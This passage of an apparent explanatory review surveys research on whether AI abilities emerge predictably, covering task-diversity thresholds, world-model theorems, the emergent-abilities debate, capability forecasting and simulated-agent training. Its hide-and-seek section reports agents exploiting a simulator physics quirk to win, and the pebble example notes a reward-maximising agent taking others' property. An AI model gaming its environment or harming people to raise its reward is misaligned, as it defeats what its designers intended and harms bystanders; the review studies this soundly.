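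All these new tasks were still regression problems, and the researchers knew the formula for the general strategy before they trained any models. An ability can therefore appear only above a threshold and still be predictable. The abilities of language models are harder to predict because no one has written down a formula for what they might learn. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them. If language models have a similar threshold, nobody can yet say whether they are above it.

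### Why variety favours general solutions, and for how long

It is odd that a network should settle on a strategy that does worse in training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between error and complexity. A network that relies on recall has to store every task, so its solution gets more complicated with each one added, while the general rule stays the same length. Neural networks tend to find simple solutions first. They move to complicated ones only when the gain in accuracy, added up over training, is large enough. In symbols,

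log odds of recall over generality = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better recall predicts the training data, and ΔK^β stands for the extra complexity of recall. The exact complexity of a solution is impossible to compute, so the researchers compressed the code and data for each strategy and took the smallest file size. They then fitted the constants α, β and γ to some of their networks. With only those three numbers, the equation predicted the outputs of other networks almost perfectly on three kinds of task.

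Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As N grows, so does the first term, until recall takes over and the network loses its ability to generalize. A bigger pool of tasks delays this loss, and the delay grows faster than the pool. When the two terms are nearly balanced, a small change in the number of tasks changes the network's behaviour a lot. Wider networks also have a smaller complexity penalty and switch to recall more readily, which suggests that larger models may need more varied tasks to keep generalizing.

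Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that networks above the threshold kept getting closer to the general strategy the longer they trained. But in later experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, networks with many tasks still drifted very slowly towards recall over very long training. If the later result is right, the threshold depends partly on when researchers stopped training.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing from first principles, with no constants to fit. Their training data consists of artificial documents. Each document has one of D topics, and a topic is simply a list of how often each of K words occurs. To predict the next word, a network can identify the topic and look up its stored frequencies. Or it can count the words so far and estimate the probability of each as

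(times the word has appeared + 1) / (words so far + K)

The counting rule works for any topic, including new ones. To learn it, the network must estimate about K² numbers, where K is the number of words in the vocabulary, however many topics there are. To learn D individual topics, it must estimate about D × K numbers. The network therefore learns the counting rule first when D is well above K/2G, where G is the amount by which counting improves on blind guessing. It specialises in its training topics once it has trained on more than roughly D × K words. With a vocabulary of 32 words and 512 topics, that is about 16,000 words of training text, and doubling the number of topics doubles that amount. Small transformers followed these predictions closely.

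On this account, variety preserves the general ability rather than creating it. The ability appears after the same amount of training whether there are many topics or very many, but it lasts longer with more variety because the specialisation that destroys it is delayed. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that specialisation is inevitable as the data grows, unless something limits the network's size or training. Their result also suggests that a model could surprise people by losing an ability, rather than by gaining one as they usually fear. If a developer kept adding data without adding variety, the model could get better at everything in its training while losing the capacity to deal with anything else.

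A limit on a network's size can make the general ability permanent. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside networks trained on long sequences drawn from ten symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depended on the one before it. Each "task" was one set of these probabilities. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 tasks memorised them. Those trained on between 94 and roughly 7,000 learned to handle new tasks, then later switched to memorising. The researchers extrapolated that, above 7,000 tasks, a network of the same size could not store them well enough for memorising to be worthwhile, so it would stay general however long it trained.

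The lower threshold depends on which of two mechanisms in the same network becomes useful first. One is a general mechanism called an induction head, which finds earlier appearances of the current symbol and reads off what came next. It forms abruptly, after a time that does not depend on the number of tasks. The other mechanism memorises the tasks, which takes longer the more tasks there are. Whichever becomes useful first then receives most of the further training, and the other stops developing. Gibson and colleagues tested this by intervening on each mechanism. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and helping memorisation by giving the network the identity of each task raised it about tenfold.

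They also trained 64 networks on 94 tasks. The networks were identical except for their random starting weights, yet some soon formed an induction head and others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps. In this case, knowing everything about a network's experience would not have been enough to predict its abilities. This result is the strongest evidence for premise 4 in this line of research, but it applies only near the threshold, and the researchers knew both possible outcomes beforehand.

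*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies a model simple enough to analyse with equations. When the model trains on 10 tasks, its error on new tasks rises during training, and when it trains on 100, the error falls steadily. The first half of premise 2 therefore holds in this and all the other systems discussed here, and most of them have a threshold. But the networks are tiny, each learns a single family of tasks, and none of them acts on anything.

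### Acting over many steps requires a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals over several steps must have a world model, an internal representation from which it could predict the effects of its actions. Researchers have long disagreed about whether intelligent agents need one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that they don't, because an agent can always look at the world itself.

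It makes strict assumptions about the environment. There is a finite number of possible states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state never change. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot that must either carry out ten repair steps in order or find an engineer and report the fault has a goal of depth ten. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

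Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a worn switch works. The observer can ask the agent to make the switch work either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times, letting the agent choose, then repeat the request with 40, 50 and so on. A competent agent picks whichever goal is more likely to succeed, so the number at which its choice changes shows roughly how reliable the switch is. The agent must therefore contain this information, whatever its design and however it learned.

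An agent needs more accurate knowledge of its environment to do well on longer tasks. If an event has a probability of one half and an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1), the formula allows the agent's estimate of that probability to be off by up to 0.24 at depth 11, but only 0.07 at depth 101. Even an agent with half the best possible success rate must have the probability right to within 0.10 at depth 101.

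The theorem does not apply to agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best for each goal, and the same action can be best under very different probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could work out even rough probabilities from the choices of a perfect agent of this kind. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that long tasks differ in kind from the short exercises that make up much of present models' experience.

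The theorem assumes that agents never fail completely at a goal, but real agents do. To test whether this matters, the researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, as any agent working in an office or on the web does.

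The theorem matters to premise 2 because a system with an accurate world model can, in principle, work out how to pursue any well-defined goal in the same environment without more experience. Richens and colleagues suggest that unplanned abilities arise this way, and their proof requires the agent to be good at only a small set of simple goals. But the theorem assumes that the agent is already competent and proves that it has a world model. It does not show that wider training will produce such an agent, or that the agent can use its world model to plan.

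The theorem also doesn't imply that anything will happen suddenly, since the error it permits shrinks smoothly as goals get deeper and the agent more reliable. It also allows large mistakes about rare events. At depth 101 with δ = 0.1, an agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible, or as nearly six times as common as it is, and still be within the theorem's error bound.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether an agent will be dangerous, since it concerns what the agent knows about consequences, not which consequences it will seek. A good world model would make an agent pursuing harmful goals more effective. But the proof also gives overseers a method, in principle, for extracting the agent's knowledge and using it to check its plans. This method becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks.

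Pursuing new goals in a familiar environment is also easier than coping with a changed environment. Suppose a warning light and a pump always come on together. Until an electrician rewires the pump, an agent can use that regularity to plan well without knowing whether one controls the other. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier result to show that coping with such changes takes strictly more knowledge, specifically of causes. An agent could therefore do well on every new goal its testers set and still make mistakes in richer surroundings.

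### Is any rich environment enough?

The theorem takes general competence as given, but people disagree about how hard it is to produce. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) took the optimistic side, four years before two of its authors, David Silver and Richard Sutton, wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Its hypothesis is that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. It also conjectures that a powerful reinforcement learner in a complex enough environment will in practice develop general intelligence.

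"Reward is Enough" argues that even a trivial goal becomes demanding in a rich world. In its example, an agent gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, the agent would have to recognise and handle pebbles, find beaches and understand tides. Later it might persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines or found a pebble-collecting company. No one would have to train these abilities separately, because each would help the agent collect more pebbles. The paper argues that, for the same reason, the designer's choice of reward hardly matters.

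They also argue that some form of intelligence would appear regardless of the surroundings, though different surroundings would lead to different abilities, as they do for people who grow up in different cultures. Their evidence is AlphaZero, which received a reward only for winning at Go but learned openings, tactics and endgames. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails.

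TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much, and that its supporters keep asserting that reward is enough instead of giving specific evidence. The criticism is largely fair, since almost any behaviour is consistent with some reward. The conjecture is easier to refute, because it predicts what will happen when developers put strong learners in rich environments. A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, objects to using a single number as the reward and considers rewards with several components. This matters for safety because an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles has no reason to avoid taking them from other people's driveways.

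Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had questioned the assumption about environments a year earlier, in 2020. He contrasted the "easy paths" hypothesis, that many environments would lead a learning system to general intelligence, with the "hard paths" hypothesis, that such environments are rare and most training ends in narrow skill. In his account, an environment that produces general intelligence must meet two conditions. General intelligence must do better there than narrow tricks, and there must be a route to it on which each small change is an improvement, because training proceeds by small changes. Without such a route, a system can get stuck on a narrow solution even where a general one would score higher.

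Ngo thought the history of AI favoured hard paths. Researchers once expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess, then Go, then the video game StarCraft, but each time they got a program that could only play the game. AlphaZero's mastery of openings and endgames then looks less impressive, since both are part of playing Go.

Nobody designed the environment in which humans became intelligent, but Ngo argued that this is very weak evidence that undesigned environments tend to produce intelligence, because only a species that did become intelligent could ask the question, however unlikely its history was. He imagined other animals having as many neurons as humans, without any added weight or energy use, and a hundred million years to evolve. He expected that most would get better at their present way of life but never discover a scientific law, because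 they would lack language, hands that can use tools, or a social life that rewards teaching.

The networks of Gibson and colleagues illustrate Ngo's point about routes on a small scale. The solution a network reached depended both on which one became useful first and on which was better in the end. Training on more tasks solved this problem for their networks, but Ngo worried that a wide range of tasks might not be enough, and that an environment might need particular features that no one has yet identified.

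GPT-3, which OpenAI released earlier in 2020, was evidence against hard paths. OpenAI had trained the language model only to predict text, yet it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples. In the discussion of his argument, Ngo agreed that GPT-3 suggested the environment mattered less than he had thought. He still found it plausible that training on text alone would level off before it produced real reasoning. Later models do reason well on unfamiliar problems, but this does not show whether text alone would have been enough, because developers have also used a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

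Others objected in 2020 that a lack of environments was not holding AI back, since researchers had plenty of games and datasets that their systems could not yet master. Ngo granted that his claim was weaker for the present than for the coming decades. Opinion shifted about six years later. According to *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), the bottleneck has moved from model capacity to the supply of experience, and agents trained in a narrow set of fixed environments often fail when the rules change.

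Recent experiments with language models only partly fit either hypothesis. In preliminary tests for *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents improved on the tasks they practised by reinforcement learning but got worse in environments they had not seen, as one would expect under the hard paths hypothesis. More variety seems to help. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones covering four kinds of exercise. The model trained on the artificial problems did better on mathematics, which neither set taught. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from zero to about 2,000 roughly doubled agents' average test scores, with smaller gains towards the upper end of that range.

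These gains came from ordinary variety and required no special ingredient, which is some evidence for easy paths. They were also gradual, but they were in using tools and solving set problems, which falls far short of founding a pebble company. If paths are easy, general abilities should grow step by step as developers widen training, which makes forecasting more feasible. If some abilities depend on a rare feature of the environment, progress towards them could look flat for years and then change quickly once somebody supplies that feature, perhaps unknowingly.

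## Do new abilities really appear suddenly?

For language models, unlike the small regression networks, most of the evidence for a threshold comes from test scores, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how to interpret them.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) introduced the newer sense of "emergent", for abilities that only larger models have, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They plotted published test scores against the amount of computation used to train each model. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew many times larger, then rose steeply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could do almost no arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some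 with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Experts have also misread the flat part of these curves. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later Google model with broadly the same design and 540 billion weights, passed the test.

### How scoring can create a jump

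Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models were improving steadily and the scoring made the improvement look sudden. Many of the tests gave credit only if the whole answer was exactly right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right. The table compares two ways of scoring the same answers.

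| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token rises by 19 percentage points, but the share of whole answers correct rises by about 80. In general, for a model with N weights and an answer of L tokens,

whole-answer accuracy ≈ pᴸ, where p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

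Here p is the accuracy per token, and c and α are constants, with α negative. The term (N/c)^α is the model's average prediction error, or loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. Raising p to the power L turns this smooth improvement into a steep one, and longer answers make it steeper.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand completely right, so a test with a hundred questions will probably record a score of zero. (Testers looking for rare harmful behaviour have the same problem.)

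Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks for a multiple-choice question if the right option is the model's most probable answer. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

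The same reasoning applies to the usual example, three-digit addition. Krakauer and colleagues cite scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If every answer had three digits and each digit were equally likely to be right, accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. Roughly doubling the model from 6 to 13 billion weights would then have added 21 points, and the nearly four doublings from 13 to 175 billion would have added 50. On this rough calculation, accuracy per digit rose more slowly with each doubling over the range where the published score jumped from 8% to 80%.

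Wei and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that among small models, larger ones assigned more probability to the right answers even though their test scores were no better. But they noted that this trend did not let anyone predict when the scores would start to rise.

### Thresholds that remain under smoother scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of various sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

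On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 11%, and then climbed gradually. Du and colleagues therefore found a threshold at which progress began on these four tests, but no sudden jump from failure to mastery. Even so, a forecast that simply extended the flat scores from before the threshold would have missed the later improvement.

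Du and colleagues rescored two exams with smoother measures, and the bend remained. One measure was the probability the model gave to the right option. Another was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps in LaMDA's results disappeared under this score. Du and colleagues also saw it improve before the threshold, but noted that someone who knows nothing can score 0.75 on a four-option question by giving each option 25%. Until the loss reached the threshold, their models did no better than that. The models had become less confident in wrong answers without getting better at picking right ones.

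The four tests with a threshold are not fully independent, since two of them use the same mathematical word problems, in English and in Chinese. The other two are exams, one in each language, and improvement on these may partly reflect models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues think the exams' difficulty better explains the threshold, since scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

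### Abrupt changes while a model is training

Comparing finished models of different sizes leaves large gaps between sizes, but researchers can also save copies of one model throughout its training and look for sudden changes inside it. The best-known such change is the formation of induction heads, the pattern-copying mechanism that also appeared in the experiments on task diversity.

An induction head in a standard transformer depends on two components in different layers. The earlier one adds to each token a record of the token before it. The later one uses these records to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley", a model with induction heads gives "Dursley" a higher probability the next time "Mrs" appears. This works for any repeated pattern, including a random one that was never in the training data.

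*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which was about 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Before the change, they typically gave the correct token less than 1.2 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Afterwards, the ratio stayed at about 1.5. The change made a visible bump in the overall loss, even though that loss averages over thousands of different predictions.

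To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the models' design so that even a one-layer model could form them. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models with only attention layers eliminated almost all of their ability to learn from context. For large models, the evidence is only correlational, and the researchers had as few as 15 saved copies of each from training.

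Even so, the timing of an abrupt change can follow a simple rule. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

Most changes are harder to spot. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that breakthroughs happen throughout training but that averaging the loss over all the data hides them. They grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways, and found sudden improvements on particular kinds of arithmetic and English text. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a character-level model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare.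 Early in training it switched from producing fragments to producing words, with no visible sign in the loss curve. This result shows that such shifts don't require a huge network, but a single tiny model can't show how common they are.

However, according to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), models learn some tasks gradually during training, even though those tasks look like breakthroughs in a comparison of finished models. The mismatch may be partly due to chance.

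Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The groups remained distinct when they replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure of error. As models grew, the share of successful ones rose gradually. But a researcher who trains just one model of each size, as is usual, may get a model that fails at one size and one that succeeds at the next, and so see a jump.

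Zhao and colleagues conclude that both sides are partly right. An individual model either has the ability or lacks it, while the probability of having it mostly changes smoothly with size. They found a minimum size below which no model succeeded, but this minimum was well below the size at which most models did. Forecasters would therefore do better to estimate the chance that a model of a given size has an ability than to look for the exact size at which the ability appears.

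The debate has settled into a compromise. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and researchers have observed sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal workings. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour come from a change in the model's internal mechanism.

### Emergent abilities and emergent intelligence

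Krakauer and colleagues think that this debate about sharpness largely misses what makes emergence interesting. A program that lacks its last essential line may do nothing useful, then work perfectly once a programmer adds it. Its performance jumps, but nobody would call that emergent. Their stricter definition of emergence requires new and simpler internal representations. One candidate is a transformer that was trained only on lists of Othello moves and learned to represent the board, although a later study described its internal model as more like a large collection of rules of thumb.

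In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues distinguished emergent abilities from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very good at arithmetic, but it cannot recognize that a method for one problem resembles a method for another, or adapt that method to a third. In their view, intelligence means solving many problems with a few compact ideas, which they sum up as "less is more". For example, physicists use the idea of an inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues judged that language models showed emergent abilities at best, and that emergent intelligence was unproven.

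GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles weaken the comparison with a calculator, though we can't tell from a good score alone whether the model used a few general ideas or many special ones. The difference affects how far an ability will carry over to new situations, but it is less important for premise 5, because a system that used many special ideas to find flaws in software could still do a lot of harm.

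Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the opposite view to Krakauer and colleagues, arguing that neural networks are emergent in the same sense as systems in physics and biology. He cites a finding that changing one starting weight by a ten-billionth can affect the outcome as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh. This sensitivity is a reason to expect the variation between training runs that Zhao and colleagues found, but it does not imply that the average result is unpredictable.

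### Why steady progress can still be surprising

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about most of the reported jumps, people could still be surprised, because they care about finished tasks and not about accuracy per token. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to near certainty over a small part of that increase.

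A modest improvement in how reliably an agent performs each step can take it from useless to dependable on long tasks. If a task has a hundred steps and any mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed about once in 170 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, which makes the change less steep, but they cannot undo others, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

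The smooth quantity is also much easier to find after the ability has appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues could count wrong digits because everyone knows what a correct sum looks like. For a task such as running a small business, there is no agreed list of steps or way to score each one. Windows on Theory notes that people may not know how to break a task down before someone has solved it. Sometimes nobody has thought of the task, so nobody is measuring progress on its parts.

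Wei and colleagues report that prompting models to "think step by step" helped with mathematical word problems only once the models had about 100 billion weights. Someone who tried this on a smaller model would reasonably have given up on it.

### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

Developers can predict a large model's overall loss quite well from smaller models, but predicting its abilities is harder. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet tell whether better methods will solve this problem.

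Average performance over many tasks or questions is the easiest to forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a programming test from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation, although results on individual problems did not always improve with size. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) gives a formula that predicts average performance across tasks from the loss, but leaves predicting performance on individual tasks to future work.

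Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, then examined each of the 46 tasks in that study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fell, rose and fell again, or showed no clear trend. The pattern for a task could also change with the details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, the trend was irregular in one research group's results but clean in another's, which used slightly different models and a different number of answer options. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that some of this irregularity may come from poor measurement, so 39% is not a fixed limit on the share of tasks that could be predictable.

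Later attempts have done better under favourable conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion weights and fitted their scores on 12 tests to a simple formula:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, C is the computation used in training, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. The formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The largest average error, on mathematical word problems, was 5.6 points. But when fitting the formula, the researchers left out any model that scored less than 5 points above chance. The method can therefore predict how fast an ability will grow once models show signs of it, but not when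 an ability that no model yet shows will first appear.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, try to detect those earlier signs. They give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps once it has read the steps before them. Using these measurements early in training, they predicted scores over an 18-fold increase in computation with about half the error of other methods. This is probably the most useful approach for anticipating new abilities, since it doesn't depend on a model already getting answers right. But somebody must choose the task and supply good solutions, so it can't predict an ability that nobody thought to look for.

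### More computation is not the same as wider experience

These studies mostly vary a model's size and how long it trains, while premise 2 is about the range of its experience. The two overlap, because a model trained on more text usually encounters more kinds of text. But many of the patterns that make forecasting possible hold only if the data stays the same.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on the finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, provided they were trained on the same data. The rule is much weaker when the training data differs. Patel and colleagues compared 18 models from different families and found that ranking them by their loss on ordinary web text predicted their scores on difficult reasoning tests poorly, with an average correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.81 for their own method. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the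 Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely because later training brings out abilities that the first stage left hidden.

Adding robot recordings or months-long tasks to a model's training changes the data, so a forecast based on earlier models may fail even if it was accurate for a larger model of the same kind. This is a reason to be less confident in such forecasts, but it does not show that the new experience will produce a sudden jump in ability.

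Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of a change in experience. They took a language model with half a billion weights, replaced its final layers with random ones, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly every copy failed to give a valid answer. With 10%, some copies failed and others learned to answer in the right format, and with more than 20%, all of them learned it. Changing the mixture had much the same effect as making the model larger. But the researchers added more of one kind of practice rather than new kinds, and most of the successful copies learned just to answer a multiple-choice question in the required format.

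## What happened when agents were trained in richer simulated worlds?

Researchers can test the effects of wider training more directly in simulated worlds. They can write a program that generates thousands of worlds and games, train an agent on most of them, and see what it does in the others. The agents in the early experiments started with random weights and had never seen ordinary text, so they learned everything they could do by acting in the simulation.

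### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes teams of agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, while the seekers got the opposite score. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents got no points for touching boxes or ramps, but the two teams went through six strategies during training.

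| New strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | Both | From early on |
| Building a shelter out of boxes and locking them | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to jump into the shelter | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Taking the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding to the shelter on top of a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
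| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later still |

Box-riding depended on a quirk of the simulator that let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. A seeker could climb a locked ramp onto a box, hold on, and slide the box across the arena. Baker and colleagues had believed that locking the ramps would be the last stage. Anyone who stopped the training after 300 million games would have reached the same conclusion, because no new strategy had appeared for nearly 200 million games.

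The rules of the arena stayed the same throughout, but new behaviour kept appearing because each team's latest tactic gave the other team a new problem to solve. This is some reason to expect surprises from AI systems that train against one another. When the researchers randomised the arena less, fewer strategies appeared, and some were cruder, such as carrying a box around as a shield.

The agents had learned fewer generally useful skills than one might expect from watching their games. Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared them with agents that started from random weights and agents previously rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both other groups on three of the tasks. But despite their long experience of building shelters, they learned to build one around a fixed cylinder slightly more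 slowly than the agents that started from random weights.

### From one game to 700,000

Two years later DeepMind tried training agents on many games at once. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. It builds each player's goal from simple relations, such as being near a purple cube, holding a yellow sphere or seeing an opponent. A task combines a game, a world and a set of other players. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks.

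Even with this much variety, the agents needed tasks of suitable difficulty. Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the system tested each candidate first and kept only those that the agent could make some progress on but had not mastered, and that an agent acting at random could not do. Removing this filter cut performance by about 65%. This result fits well with Richard Ngo's argument that a learner needs a route made of small improvements, though here an automatic procedure supplied the route.

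The final agents scored at least some points on every unseen test task that a person could have solved, though meeting the goal for a single moment of a two-minute game was enough. On a smaller set of hand-designed tasks, the agents averaged at least 65% of the best possible score. These tasks included hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which had not appeared in training. But the agents had played games in which they had to keep another player in view while that player pursued some other goal, so hide-and-seek was a new combination of familiar parts.

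In one test, an agent had to reach a pyramid on a raised floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation the training program could not produce. The agent circled for a while, then began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed leaning against the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues accept that the agent may have been throwing things simply because it did not know what else to do. DeepMind adds that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it happens consistently. Throwing objects around and then using a lucky result is still a useful habit in an unfamiliar place, and nobody had trained it directly.

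The agents' dispositions also changed during training. Stooke and colleagues had copies saved at different stages play a version of "chicken", in which each player can either cooperate or try to dominate. Better-trained agents cooperated more with copies of themselves, but they tended to dominate copies from very early in training. The researchers suggest that it may be harder to cooperate with a weak partner. A tester who watched an agent play only against its equals would have overestimated how cooperative it was.

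The 2021 training varied the goals and layouts but kept the physics the same. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes a successor called AdA, whose training also varied some of the world's rules. In one task, for example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they came close together. Some of these rules were hidden, so the agent had to experiment. It got several tries at each task and could remember the earlier ones, but its weights did not change during testing.

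The researchers gave AdA and a group of people 30 new, hand-designed tasks. Both improved at about the same rate with more tries. The people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. They could still do a few tasks that AdA could not. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happened in AdA's training, even though that training covered an enormous range of experience.

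The team also ran something close to a controlled test of premise 2. They trained networks of the same size on tasks drawn from a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion. The networks trained on the larger pool did better on unseen tasks, especially those where scores were lowest. Larger networks benefited more from the extra variety, as Wurgaft and colleagues' work on small transformers would suggest. This supports the first half of premise 2 for agents that act in a world, but comparing only two pools cannot reveal a threshold. Performance rose smoothly when the team increased the size of the network or its memory across many values.

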